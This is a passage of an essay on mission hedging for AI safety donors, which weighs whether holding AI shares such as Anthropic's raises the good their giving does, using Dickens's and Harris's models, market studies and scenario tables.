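The same method applies to a safety donor with $100 million. Suppose AI progress over the next few years is equally likely to be fast or slow. AI shares turn the money into $200 million in the fast world and $50 million in the slow one, while the market as a whole turns it into $125 million in both. A dollar does 3 units of good in the fast world, where the dangers are more urgent, and 1 unit in the slow world.

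With AI shares, the donor does 600 million units of good in the fast world and 50 million in the slow one, an average of 325 million. With the market portfolio, the donor does 375 million and 125 million, an average of 250 million. The expected amount of money is $125 million either way, so the entire 75-million-unit difference comes from covariance. On average, the donor with AI shares does as much good as someone who was certain to have $162.5 million. If the period lasted five years, this advantage would be equivalent to an extra return of a little over 5% a year.

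The example assumes that the shares fall only when progress is slow. *AI stocks could crash*, an online essay on how a market fall would affect AI safety, points out that some of the damage could occur without much changing when advanced AI arrives. The donor would then have less money to meet the same need.

### How much should a donor hold?

Those figures also treat every dollar in the same world as equally useful, although later dollars usually go to weaker proposals. Economists use a number called risk aversion to measure how fast the value of extra money falls as the total grows. At a risk aversion of 0, an extra dollar is always worth the same. At 1, doubling the donor's money halves the value of an extra dollar, and at 2 it cuts the value to a quarter.

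The next table shows the two-world example at different levels of risk aversion. The middle column gives the guaranteed sum that would be as good as putting everything into AI shares. For the market portfolio, that sum is always $125 million.

| Risk aversion | Value of holding only AI shares | Best fraction to hold in AI shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $162.5 million | 100% |
| 1 | $141 million | 83% |
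| 1.5 | $128 million | 58% |
| 2 | $114 million | 45% |

Holding only AI shares is barely better than holding none at a risk aversion of 1.5, and worse at 2. A mixture is better than either. So even in an example that strongly favors AI shares, a cautious donor should sell about half of them.

Michael Dickens, a researcher who writes about investing for donors, derived a general formula for the best amount:

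w = ρσ_b / (γσ_h)

The values below come from *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, in which Dickens applied the model to AI.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| w | Fraction of the donor's wealth to put into the hedge | To be calculated |
| ρ | Correlation between the hedge's return and the growth of the problem | 0.3 |
| σ_b | Yearly volatility of the problem, here the pace of AI progress | 14% |
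| γ | Risk aversion | 1.5 |
| σ_h | Yearly volatility of the hedge | 25% |

The numerator is 0.3 × 0.14 = 0.042 and the denominator is 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375, so w is 0.112, or about 11%. The formula assumes that impact per dollar rises in proportion to the size of the problem, so a problem 10% larger makes each dollar 10% more useful.

This 11% is in addition to the AI shares that the donor would own anyway through a diversified fund. Dickens uses "hedge" to mean the part of an investment that does not move with the general market. An investor can get this by buying AI shares and selling an equal amount of the general market. If AI companies made up 10% of the fund, a donor who moved 11% of their wealth from the fund into AI shares would end up with about 20% in AI.

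The formula is closely related to Harris's measure. With these values, the hedge's mission-correlated return is 0.3 × 0.14 × 0.25, or about 1.05% a year. Dividing that by risk aversion times the hedge's variance (σ_h squared) gives the same 11%. The standard formula for how much of a risky asset to hold, which the economist Robert Merton derived in 1969, has the same form but uses the asset's expected return above cash instead of the mission-correlated return. So for Dickens's donor, a good hedge is like an asset with a slightly higher return.

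The best holding is smaller when the hedge is more volatile. Shares in a single AI company might have a yearly volatility of 60%. With the same correlation of 0.3, the best holding would be less than 5% of the donor's wealth. Many Anthropic employees probably have far more than 5% of their wealth in Anthropic shares.

Dickens tried a range of inputs and found that the hedge should make up between 1.7% and 29% of the portfolio. The low figure comes from assuming a correlation of 0.25 and a problem as steady as global carbon dioxide emissions, which have a volatility of about 3% a year. The high figure comes from assuming a correlation of 0.9 and a volatility of 20%. Dickens later called 0.9 too optimistic and put the upper limit for the correlation at about 0.5, which would lower the top of the range to roughly 18%.

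These percentages give the hedge as a share of everything donors hold, including what they bought with borrowed money, while the 11% is a share of their own wealth. In Dickens's model, donors borrow to invest more than they own, and at a risk aversion of 1.5 they hold diversified assets worth about 165% of their wealth. As a share of all their holdings, the 11% would be about 6%.

The gain from hedging is small even at the best allocation. In the worked example, the first dollar in the hedge brings the full benefit of 1.05% a year. Each further dollar adds more risk than the one before, so the net benefit falls to zero by the last dollar. The average benefit is therefore about 0.5% a year on 11% of the donor's wealth, or 0.06% on all of it. For a donor with $100 million, that is about $60,000 a year. Dickens also finds a small gain, with hedging raising expected utility by 0.01% to 0.3%.

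Dickens concluded that donors with a large legacy holding, an undiversified investment kept for historical reasons, should diversify before hedging. He considered a donor with half their money in such a holding and half in a diversified portfolio. Each dollar moved out of the legacy holding did more good in the diversified portfolio than in the hedge, even with inputs that strongly favored hedging.

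The size of the risks explains this result. To account for risk, the model deducts half of risk aversion times variance each year. The deduction is 27% a year for someone with all their wealth in a share with 60% volatility, compared with about 2.4% for a fund with 18% volatility. The share's mission-correlated return, at a correlation of 0.3, is only 2.5% a year. Mission hedging is therefore not a good reason for an Anthropic employee to keep all their shares.

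A donor who gives a small part of a field's money can reasonably accept more risk than this, because their own gains and losses hardly change what the field can afford, although what other donors hold then matters. The comparison also depends on borrowing, since much of the diversified portfolio's appeal in Dickens's model is that donors can borrow to enlarge it. In his essay on AI, he concluded that donors who cannot borrow should probably put some additional money into the hedge, because they would give up little expected return by choosing AI shares.

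### When the argument reverses

The argument reverses if a dollar does less good when AI shares are high. If a dollar did 1 unit of good in the fast world and 3 in the slow one, AI shares would produce 175 million units on average and the market portfolio 250 million, so the donor should own fewer AI shares than an ordinary investor. If a dollar did the same good in both worlds, the expected good would be equal, and a donor with any risk aversion would prefer the market portfolio.

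If AI advances quickly, a dollar could do less good because it arrives too late. Research takes years, and money cannot buy much of it if powerful AI is only months away. Hillebrandt saw a similar possibility for climate change. At first, more warming makes each dollar more useful, but beyond some point money may achieve little, even as fossil fuel shares keep rising. Dickens considered a scenario for AI in which the outcome is good only if researchers finish enough safety work in time. Faster progress makes that less likely, which could reduce the value of extra research. In a discussion attached to the *Mission-correlated investing* entry on an effective altruism website, Harris said the key assumption behind an AI portfolio is that money is more cost-effective if advanced AI comes soon.

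In some causes, money does more good when the problem is getting better. The right strategy may then be mission leveraging, which means holding assets that gain value as the problem improves. Harris gives an example from animal welfare. If plant-based meat sells well in one country, it may be able to succeed elsewhere, so campaigns to introduce it in new markets become more promising. A donor who plans to fund such campaigns should own shares in plant-based meat companies, because they will then have the most money when the campaigns work best.

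*Mission correlation, more than just hedging*, also by Harris, explains that hedging and leveraging both raise the expected amount of good because the donor has more money when each dollar does more good, but they differ in their effect on risk. Suppose that in the two-world example, other people's actions produce 400 million units of good in the fast world and 1 billion in the slow one. If the donor holds the market portfolio, their contribution brings the totals to 775 million and 1.125 billion, a gap of 350 million. With AI shares, the gap shrinks to 50 million because the donor does the most good in the worse world, which makes the shares a hedge in the ordinary sense.

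Now suppose the fast world is better: other people produce 1 billion units of good there, compared with 400 million in the slow world. AI shares still raise the average by 75 million units, but they widen the gap between the worlds from 850 million to 1.15 billion. A donor who mainly wants to avoid terrible outcomes might decide against the shares for that reason. Safety donors often have this aim, so they have reason to consider both which world is worse and where their money would do more good.

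### Hedging and expecting to beat the market

Many people own AI shares simply because they expect them to do better than other investments. In Harris's decomposition, this reason concerns the expected return, while hedging concerns the covariance. Someone saving for retirement could hold AI shares for their expected return but would have no use for the hedge.

Dickens wrote that buying AI shares to beat the market is ordinary profit-seeking, "not mission hedging". Jonas Vollmer built an early model of an AI portfolio in response to Hillebrandt's essay. Vollmer separated hedging from profit-seeking by assuming that AI companies would earn no more on average than the global market. Without that assumption, Vollmer wrote, "we're just making a bet on AI".

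The two benefits can occur together. Suppose the donor in the two-world example thinks the fast world has a 70% chance, while share prices reflect a 50% chance. By the donor's estimate, AI shares are worth $155 million on average, compared with $125 million for the market, and do 135 million more units of good. Of this gain, 72 million units come from the higher expected return and 63 million from the covariance. If the 50% estimate is right, the gain from the higher expected return disappears, but the covariance still adds 75 million units, as long as a dollar does more good in the fast world.

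To beat the market, a donor has to know something that other investors do not. People who work at AI companies may sometimes have such knowledge, and those who kept their Anthropic shares have done well so far. The online essay *Most donors get risk wrong* calls the staff's reluctance to sell earlier in 2026 a bet that paid off, but advises large donors to take less risk with their wealth and more with their grants. The staff's profits are not evidence for mission hedging, because that depends on whether safety money did more good as the shares rose.

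The two arguments can also lead to different decisions after a price rise. A donor who bought AI shares because they seemed underpriced should sell once the price reaches what the donor thinks they are worth, and may want to keep them all until then. A donor following Dickens's formula tries to keep a roughly constant fraction of their wealth in the hedge. If that donor had held 11% of their wealth in Anthropic shares on November 24, and their other investments had not changed in value, that fraction would have grown to about 16% by December 4. They would then have sold nearly a third of their shares to get back to 11%, even if they expected the price to keep rising.

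## Do AI shares in fact rise when safety money is most needed?

The example that led to an 11% holding of AI shares assumed a correlation of 0.3 between the hedge's return and AI progress. The figure comes from *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress* (2022), in which Dickens tried to measure how closely any investment follows AI. At the time, the best AI research took place inside companies such as Google, whose share prices depended mostly on other things, so he had to use substitutes. Some of his numbers are now out of date, but his test shows what has to be true for AI shares to work as a hedge.

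### Dickens's test in 2022

A hedge against fast AI progress is useful only if progress can differ from what people expect. If everyone knew the pace in advance, donors could plan for it. Dickens used three methods to estimate how much the pace varies from year to year.

| Measure of AI progress | Data | Yearly volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of a typical US industry | 66 industries, 1973–2013 | 17.6%, or 19.9% relative to the whole market |
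| Scores on AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability | Dozens of tests, 1985–2019 | 15.4% |
| Forecasts of when general AI will arrive | The forecasting site Metaculus, 2022 | About 9% across forecasters, about 4% over time |

The revenue figures are based on the most data but are the least related to AI. The forecasts concern the kind of progress that safety donors care about, but there were few of them, and turning a date into a rate of progress takes some guesswork. Dickens used the inverse of the number of years left, so a forecast of 20 years counts as progress of 5% a year. Weighting the three measures equally gives a volatility of 13.7%.

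He then looked for investments that move with AI progress. Across all industries, the average correlation between an industry's revenue and its share returns was 0.21. It fell to 0.04 after he subtracted the general market from both. The second number is more relevant to a hedge, since a donor can get the market's return from any index fund.

Semiconductors were the closest industry to AI with a long enough share price record. Their shares had a correlation of 0.17 with benchmark scores, compared with 0.15 for the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. They correlated more strongly with growth in the size of AI models, at 0.33 to 0.52 depending on the measure of size, but the S&P 500's correlations were again fairly close. All of these comparisons use at most 14 years of data, so a correlation like 0.17 could easily be due to chance.

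Dickens concluded that a simple basket of shares would have a correlation with AI progress of at most 0.3, and that a carefully chosen one was unlikely to exceed 0.5. An investment bank could in theory sell a contract that pays out when AI progress speeds up, which would track progress much more closely, but he expected the bank to charge too much for it.

The next table shows how strong the correlation must be for a donor's next dollar to do more good in the hedge than in a global portfolio of shares and bonds. It assumes the donor can borrow to enlarge the global portfolio.

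| Volatility of AI progress | Correlation at which hedging wins |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 15% | 0.3 |
| 10% | 0.5 |
| Below 10% | No plausible correlation is high enough |

With a correlation of 0.2, hedging with AI shares did worse than the global portfolio in every row of the table. Even with optimistic inputs, it also did worse than a portfolio of shares chosen for traits that have been associated with high returns in the past, such as a low price relative to the company's assets. But if AI shares beat the market by one percentage point a year, they did better than the global portfolio even at a volatility of 10% and a correlation of 0.2. A small disagreement about expected returns can therefore matter more than what Dickens measured.

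He was 70% confident that AI safety donors should not mission hedge with their next dollar, and 60% confident that they should not hold extra AI shares for any reason. He also gave a 20% chance that he had missed a critically important consideration.

### The compounding model

These results assume that a dollar becomes more useful in proportion to the pace of AI progress. Dickens justified this by comparing research to drawing ideas from an urn, with the most promising ideas coming out first. If advanced AI is far away, one more draw adds little because someone else will probably draw the crucial idea eventually. Each draw matters more when little time is left, since few remain.

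His second model still assumes that research money has diminishing value, but it lets the donor's wealth grow until transformative AI arrives, at an uncertain date. In this model, hedging did worse than not hedging for every plausible set of inputs. The hedge would have needed a yearly volatility of about 300% to do better.

Suppose a donor has $100 million and AI is equally likely to arrive in 5 years or 30. A diversified portfolio grows by 8% a year in both cases. AI shares grow by 12% a year if AI arrives early and 4% if it arrives late, so their average growth rate is also 8%.

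| AI arrives in | Diversified portfolio | AI shares |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $147 million | $176 million |
| 30 years | $1,006 million | $324 million |

The shares do better for only 5 years if AI arrives early but do worse for 30 years if it arrives late, so the donor gains $29 million in the first case and loses $682 million in the second. Each dollar gained is worth more than each dollar lost because the donor is poorer when AI arrives early. Yet even at a risk aversion of 2, the loss outweighs the gain by almost two to one.

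This result applies to the next dollar, given what donors held in 2022. If all donors could have rearranged their investments at once, under the same model they would still have put roughly 4% to 16% of their holdings into the hedge. The model also assumes that donors save their money until AI arrives. Safety groups need to pay salaries now, and research that starts in the last year before AI arrives is unlikely to finish in time, so the model probably overstates the value of waiting.

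### What has changed since 2022

Donors can now buy shares in Anthropic, whose main business is frontier AI, which largely solves the problem Dickens had with Google. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) reported that Anthropic was widely seen as a proxy for AI shares in general. OpenAI has indicated that it may list in 2027.

The share price still reflects a lot besides AI progress. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) gives a low of $73.85 in the week after the listing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) reports that the shares had reached $123.18 by December 3. The price therefore rose by two-thirds in under two weeks, and views of how soon dangerous AI will arrive should not have changed that much in that time.

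Another difficulty is that the hedge pays off only if AI advances faster than investors expect. Investors were paying about 40 times Anthropic's sales over the previous year, and an analyst told BNN Bloomberg that the growth plan was "largely priced in". If AI advances only as quickly as investors already expect, the dangers will grow but the shares may not rise.

The best direct evidence on how shares respond to new AI models comes from *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026). The paper measures weekly growth in AI use from January 2024 to April 2026, using records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models. It then ranks listed companies by how closely their shares moved with that growth. Over the five days around a release by a frontier developer, shares in the most exposed companies beat those in the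 least exposed by 1.7%. Adjusting for other known influences on share returns reduced the difference to 0.9%, which was only weakly significant. Other releases had less effect.

This is the direction a hedger would hope for, and it is better evidence than Dickens had. But the study measures exposure to the use of AI, not to its development. The most exposed industry was retail, and Anthropic was not yet listed. A retailer whose shares rise when a better model comes out might be a reasonable hedge, though few safety donors would think to buy one. The study also found that exposed companies did better in weeks without a frontier release, by about 0.34% a week. This could mean that investors gradually came to expect more from AI during an unusually good period, which may not continue.

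### What bond prices say about transformative AI

Other economists have looked at government bonds, which have no direct link to AI companies' profits. In theory, long-term interest rates should rise if investors expect AI to make people much richer or to kill them, because either expectation gives people less reason to save.

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found the opposite. They studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term US interest rates fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases at which Metaculus forecasters moved their predicted date for general AI closer. After correcting for the number of bonds tested, the result was statistically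 significant with a window of 15 trading days on either side of each release, but not with a window of 30.

In their simplest model, a typical release lowered either expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. They also discuss explanations in which AI still raises growth. For example, the gains may go to wealthy people who save most of their income in bonds.

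The main lesson for a safety donor may be that such prices reveal little about danger. In the model, "extreme outcome" covers both human extinction and a world so rich that nobody lacks anything. A bond payment is worthless in either case, so both have the same effect on the bond's price. Safety donors want to know which outcome is more likely, but they can't learn that from the price.

The response also seems to depend on whether a model has open weights, which anyone can download and modify. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) added open models to make a sample of 47. Interest rates fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by about as much around open ones. Forecasts of when general AI would arrive moved similarly around both. Share prices may therefore respond to who profits from AI as well as how capable it is.

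### A hedge that other investors also want

Like safety donors, people who fear losing their jobs to AI might want more money if AI advances quickly, and they could buy AI shares as insurance. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models how this buying affects the share price. The paper replaces a 2025 draft called *Hedging the AI Singularity*, and AI agents wrote most of both versions. Chen admits in the new preface that a later proposition, about blocking AI development, is incorrect as written. The pricing result is separate from that proposition and simple enough to follow.

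In the model, each year brings a small chance of a "singularity" that makes the economy 50% larger but leaves the typical household 25% poorer, because the gains go to people who own private stakes in AI. Listed AI shares pay more when this happens, so households bid up their price. If the chance is 1% a year, investors pay 26.5 times the yearly dividend for AI shares and 13.3 times for other shares.

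A high price means a low expected return. The model's figures imply that AI shares would return two to three percentage points a year less than other shares. If the chance of a singularity were 0.1% a year, the difference would be about half a point. Dickens assumed that AI shares earn the same return as the market, and in his worked example the first dollar in the hedge brings a benefit of only 1.05% a year. If Chen is right that the difference is two to three points, other people's demand for the hedge has made it too expensive for a typical safety donor.

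In the model, danger can also lower the price of AI shares. If a singularity has a 20% chance of causing human extinction, the price falls from 26.5 times the dividend to 20.5 times, because extinction would leave no shareholders to receive dividends. Investors who became convinced that AI was deadly would then pay less for AI shares when safety money was most needed.

### Five ways the next few years could go

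The average correlation between share prices and AI progress hides large differences between possible futures. The table covers the case of a donor who holds shares in one AI company.

| Case | Share price | Need for safety work | Time left to spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and dangerous progress | Probably rises | Rises sharply | Short |
| Fast progress, alignment going well | Rises | Falls | Short, but this matters less |
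| Financial bust, capabilities still rising | Falls sharply | Keeps rising | Little changed |
| A rival overtakes the company | Falls | Unchanged or higher | Unchanged or shorter |
| Regulation slows AI | Probably falls | Less urgent | Longer |

Mission hedging was designed for periods of fast and dangerous progress, and early December 2026 was a mild example. Anthropic's shares reached a record on December 3, and the German market report *AKTIE IM FOKUS* (2026) linked the company to a growing debate about AI safety. The price and public concern were both high, as a hedger would expect, although EconoTimes reported the same day that US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography from recent AI advances. But the shares were also recovering from a general sell-off, and a few days of trading are not enough to separate the two causes.

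Dickens noted that AI shares are useful as a hedge only if AI progress speeds up well before transformative AI arrives, so that donors have time to sell their shares and researchers have time to use the money. In 2022 he thought there was a 70% chance that the final stage would be too sudden for this. Investors have had more warning than that so far, as Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion to over $1 trillion during 2026. But a donor whose shares are locked up until May 2027 could not sell them to respond to a crisis this winter.

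If AI advances quickly and alignment goes well, AI companies could be worth even more, because customers would trust their products and governments would have less reason to intervene. Safety donors who hold the shares would then have the most money when the field needed it least. They could give it to other causes, but this possibility counts against AI shares as a way to pay for safety work. Donors who are confident that the shares will rise should therefore ask how much of that confidence depends on alignment going well.

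In the third case, AI companies' shares fall while their technology keeps advancing. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) argues that AI can thrive even if many of its investors lose money, as happened with telecommunications in the late 1990s. Many of the companies that built the networks went bankrupt, but people eventually used what they had built. Data centers would likewise still exist after an AI bust, and surviving companies might rent them cheaply. Less investment could slow progress somewhat, though perhaps not for a year or two.

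The sell-off of November 2026 shows how this could start. The Nasdaq fell 10% in a week, although the chipmaker Nvidia had just reported that its revenue had more than doubled in a year. Croucher points to high interest rates, doubts about the debt that pays for data centers, and turmoil in Nvidia's management, none of which made AI systems less capable or less dangerous.

A rival's success would hurt a donor who owns shares in only one AI company. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) reports that on November 23, Nvidia's shares rose by more than 30% at one point and many other AI shares gained, while Anthropic's fell. The cause was the return of Nvidia's chief executive, but a better model from a competitor could have the same effect. Safety work would then be at least as urgent as before, especially if the new leading company were less careful or the race intensified.

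Owning several AI companies reduces this problem but does not remove it. OpenAI is still private, and a donor may not be able to buy shares in a Chinese developer. If the rival gives its model away, there may be no winning company to invest in. Björkegren found some sign that AI-linked US technology shares did worse around open-weight releases than around closed ones, particularly in 2023 and 2024, but the data were too noisy for a firm conclusion.

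If regulation slowed AI, a donor's shares would probably fall. But losing money would matter least in this case, because researchers would have more time and donations this year would be less urgent. Investors seem to take such risks into account. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) finds that companies' exposure to some kinds of news about AI risk is related to their share returns, and that some of the peaks in this news came mainly from laws and government policy.

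There are exceptions. New rules create work for safety groups, which may need to advise regulators or test models. Rules could also raise a particular company's value. For example, a ban on powerful open-weight models would remove some of Anthropic's competitors. If a serious accident led to the rules, shares could fall while demand for safety work rose.

### Putting the cases together

The following illustrative numbers show what $100 of AI shares would be worth in each case and how much good a dollar would then do, given both the need and the time left.

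| Case | Value of AI shares | Good per dollar | Total good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and dangerous | $250 | 2 | 500 |
| Fast, alignment going well | $250 | 0.5 | 125 |
| Financial bust | $40 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Rival overtakes | $40 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Regulation | $70 | 1 | 70 |
| Average, if equally likely | $130 | 1.3 | 163 |

A donor with an investment worth $130 in every case would do 169 units of good on average, slightly more than the donor with AI shares. The shares do better in both cases of fast progress, especially the dangerous one, but their losses in the other three cases outweigh that advantage.

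The result changes if fast and dangerous progress is more likely. Suppose its probability is 40% and each of the other cases has a probability of 15%. The AI shares then do 247 units of good on average, compared with 236 for a steady investment with the same average value. With these numbers, the shares do more good than the steady investment if the probability of fast and dangerous progress is above about 26%. Many safety donors would put it higher. Others think a bust is more likely, and they would reach the opposite conclusion even if they agreed about everything else.

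### Does buying the shares speed AI up?

Any benefit from hedging could disappear if the investment helped AI companies build dangerous systems sooner. Dickens listed this among the objections that might defeat the strategy but left it out of his calculations. Whether an investment has this effect depends largely on whether the company receives the money.

When a company sells new shares in a private funding round or a public offering, it receives the money. Anthropic received about $91.6 billion from its listing and can spend it on computing and staff. Later trades on the Nasdaq are between investors, so the money goes to whoever sold the shares. For example, Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*, reported that the investment firm ARK had bought $90.8 million of Anthropic shares as the price slid.

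Such trades can still help the company indirectly, because a higher share price makes it cheaper to raise capital and to pay employees in shares. Keeping shares has much the same effect as buying them, because it leaves fewer for other investors. The objection therefore also applies to Anthropic employees who keep their shares, even if they never bought any.

*When to diversify?*, which Harris wrote with Dickens in 2022, reports his research group's estimate that each extra dollar invested in an average US listed company makes the company about 3 cents larger. The effect should be smaller for the largest companies, which now include Anthropic. But AI companies are raising and spending outside money unusually quickly, so a higher share price might help them more than an established company that pays for its own growth.

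In Dickens's worked example, a donor with $100 million puts $11 million into the hedge and gains the equivalent of about $60,000 a year, or $300,000 over five years. At 3 cents per dollar invested, the hedge would also make AI companies about $330,000 larger. That would cancel the benefit only if each extra dollar in an AI company did almost as much harm as a dollar of safety money does good.

The objection seems unlikely to hold for most safety donors, because the world spends far more on building AI than on making it safe. Croucher cites forecasts that the largest US technology companies could invest about $5.5 trillion by 2030, while the yearly safety budget is around $300 million. An extra dollar therefore increases safety spending by a much larger proportion. The objection is stronger if AI shares are a poor hedge, because halving the correlation halves the best amount to hold but cuts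 the benefit to a quarter.

It is also much stronger for private funding rounds. If no other investor would have taken the donor's place, each dollar invested gives the company a full extra dollar to spend, over 30 times Harris's estimate for listed shares.

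## What is lost when many donors hold the same shares?

In the five cases above, the value of a dollar depends on the need for safety work and the time left to do it. A dollar's value also depends on how much money other donors have, and many of them own the same shares. Their holdings rise and fall together, which is called correlated exposure, so each dollar they give has less impact when the shares pay off.

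### The two worlds again, with everyone in AI shares

The donor in the earlier two-world example has $100 million. AI shares turn it into $200 million if AI progress is fast and $50 million if it is slow, while the market portfolio turns it into $125 million either way. This time, safety work is equally urgent in both worlds, but the other safety donors have $3 billion and keep all of it in AI shares, so they will have $6 billion in the fast world and $1.5 billion in the slow one.

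Assume too that good proposals are limited. The best $2 billion of them do 3 units of good per dollar, the next $2 billion do 2, and everything after that does 1. In the fast world, the other donors pay for the first $4 billion and spend the rest on the weakest proposals, so an extra dollar does 1 unit of good. In the slow world, they run out of money with $500 million of the best proposals still unfunded, so an extra dollar does 3.

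| | Fast world | Slow world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other donors' money | $6 billion | $1.5 billion | $3.75 billion |
| Good done by an extra dollar | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Good done by the donor with AI shares | 200 million | 150 million | 175 million |
| Good done by the donor with the market portfolio | 125 million | 375 million | 250 million |

The donor with AI shares has as much money on average but does 30% less good. Over five years, that is like losing about 7% a year.

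The other donors lose too. They do 12 billion units of good in the fast world and 4.5 billion in the slow one, an average of 8.25 billion. With the market portfolio, they would have $3.75 billion in both worlds and would do 9.5 billion units, so holding the same shares reduces the good they do by 13%. If they diversified, an extra dollar would do 2 units of good in either world, and the first donor could own AI shares without any loss. Whether AI shares reduce the good a donor does therefore depends on what the other donors own.

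### When the need rises too

The original version of the example favored AI shares because a dollar did three times as much good in the fast world. But if all the other donors hold AI shares, they have four times as much money in the fast world as in the slow one. At a risk aversion of 1, that cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter. Even with three times the need, the dollar would do only three-quarters as much good in the fast world as in the slow one, so AI shares no longer work as a hedge.

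The next table uses the same two worlds. It gives the largest fraction of the field's money that can be in AI shares before one more donor would do better holding the market portfolio.

| Need in the fast world, compared with the slow one | Risk aversion 1 | Risk aversion 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Three times as great | 83% | 45% |
| Twice as great | 56% | 29% |
| 1.5 times as great | 33% | 17% |
| The same | 0% | 0% |

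The first row matches the best fractions for a single donor in the earlier version because the field as a whole faces the same choice as one very large donor. A small donor should add AI shares if the field owns too few and avoid them if it owns too many.

AI safety may soon have too many donors holding the same shares. If 5% of the $248 billion in Anthropic's four charitable channels goes to safety, that would be about $12 billion, more than Moskovitz's entire fortune, which must also fund global health and other causes. AI shares would then make up well over half of the wealth behind safety work. According to the table, another donor should buy them only if fast progress raises the need steeply and extra money loses its value slowly.

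### Harris's estimates

Harris and Dickens estimated both effects in 2022, soon after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had funded effective altruist causes. They estimated a mission-correlated return of −10% a year, with a range of −24% to −2%, for a very risky asset that makes up 30% of like-minded donors' wealth. For AI shares as a hedge, they estimated +1% a year, with a range of 0.4% to 3%. They warned readers not to take the numbers literally because they had not done much research on the inputs.

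The −10% and +1% apply to different donors, so they can't be added to give a −9% return on AI shares. The −10% is for a donor to any effective altruist cause who owns one volatile company that other donors already own heavily. The harm comes from swings in the total amount of money. The +1% is for a donor who funds only AI safety and buys AI shares because faster progress makes the work more urgent. It assumes Dickens's correlation of 0.3.

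A donor needs to estimate both effects for the same share. For a single AI company with a yearly volatility of 60%, Dickens's inputs give a benefit of about 2.5% a year. If the company makes up 30% of the field's money and the other 70% does not move with it, the cost at a risk aversion of 1 is roughly 0.3 × 0.6², or 10.8% a year, close to the −10% estimate. The net effect is a loss of about 8% a year. The benefit and the cost balance when the company makes up 7% of the field's money.

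Volatility matters so much because the cost rises with its square and the benefit only in proportion to it. At a volatility of 27%, the cost would be about 2.2% a year and the benefit 1.1%, and the two would be equal at about 16% of the field's money.

### The risk of a single share

*The Risk of Concentrating Wealth in a Single Asset* (Dickens 2022), which covers every US stock from 1960 to 2015, reports an average volatility of 27% for the largest 1% of companies, 40% for the next-largest 9%, and 64% for the smallest companies. The US market as a whole had a volatility of about 16%.

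Anthropic belongs with the first group by size, but its share price has been more volatile so far. *앤트로픽 상장 구조, 보호예수 해제 전에 읽을 숫자 5개* (Lee 2026), a Korean analysis of the listing, gives closing prices of $82.79 on November 25 and $111.78 on December 2, a rise of 35% in a week. A share with a volatility of 27% typically moves by less than 4% in a week. Anthropic's price may have moved more partly because only 8.6% of its outstanding shares are available to trade, by Lee's count. If so, it could become less volatile as lock-ups end.

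Dickens found that the average stock returned about as much as the market with two to three times the risk. He estimated that moving from a single stock to a global portfolio was historically worth as much as an extra guaranteed return of 3.7% a year, assuming a risk aversion of 4 and some borrowing. Effective altruists had roughly $30 billion in concentrated investments at the time, so the gain could have exceeded $1 billion a year. Dickens settled on $500 million or more a year, partly because some of that money was probably already spread across US shares.

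Most stocks also return less than the average. Hendrik Bessembinder's *Do stocks outperform Treasury bills?* (2018) compares US stocks since 1926 with one-month Treasury bills, which are very short loans to the US government. Most stocks returned less over their lifetimes than the bills did. The best 4% of companies accounted for the market's entire net gain, and the rest together only matched the bills.

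*One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets* (Bessembinder, 2026) extended the study to cover 29,754 stocks through the end of 2025. The trade publication Hedge Fund Alpha reports an average lifetime return of 30,621% and a median of −6.87%, so more than half of the stocks lost money. Only 41% beat Treasury bills, according to Morningstar's *Why Most Stocks Aren't Worth Owning*, and 46 stocks produced half of the $91 trillion in gains. Outside the United States, 57.4% of stocks did worse than US Treasury bills between 1991 and 2020, according to *Do stocks outperform Treasury bills?*, a summary of Bessembinder's work by the W. P. Carey School of Business.

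Compounding causes much of the gap between the average and the median. Suppose a share either gains 50% or loses 40% each year, with equal probability. Its average return is 5% a year, so over 20 years $100 grows to an average of $265, but a few very lucky owners pull up that average. A typical owner has ten good years and ten bad ones, and ends up with $35.

These findings apply only loosely to Anthropic. The study counts all stocks equally, so its results mostly reflect companies far smaller than Anthropic, and a company worth over $1 trillion is much less likely to disappear than a typical one. But anyone who keeps the shares now earns only the returns from today's price onward, however well the company did before.

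A charity faces more risk when its donors all own shares in the same company than when they own shares in different ones. Suppose 1,000 equally rich donors each put everything into one share with a volatility of 60%, of which about 58 points are specific to the company. If each donor picks a different company, their good and bad luck largely cancels out, and the company-specific part falls to less than 2 points for the group. It stays at about 58 points if they all pick the same company.

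### The employee share sale of April 2026

The share sale that Anthropic planned in February was its employees' only chance to reduce this exposure before the listing. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026), the price matched that month's funding round, which valued the company at $350 billion before the new investment.

The sale closed in April, and staff offered fewer shares than investors wanted. Drecksler (2026) reported in *Anthropic closes tender offer below its $6B target as employees hold shares* that some buyers got all the shares they asked for, while others could spend only part of the money they had set aside. Drecksler attributed the shortfall to employees' optimism ahead of a possible listing. They had reason to be optimistic, since Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown from $19 billion to more than $30 billion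 in about a month.

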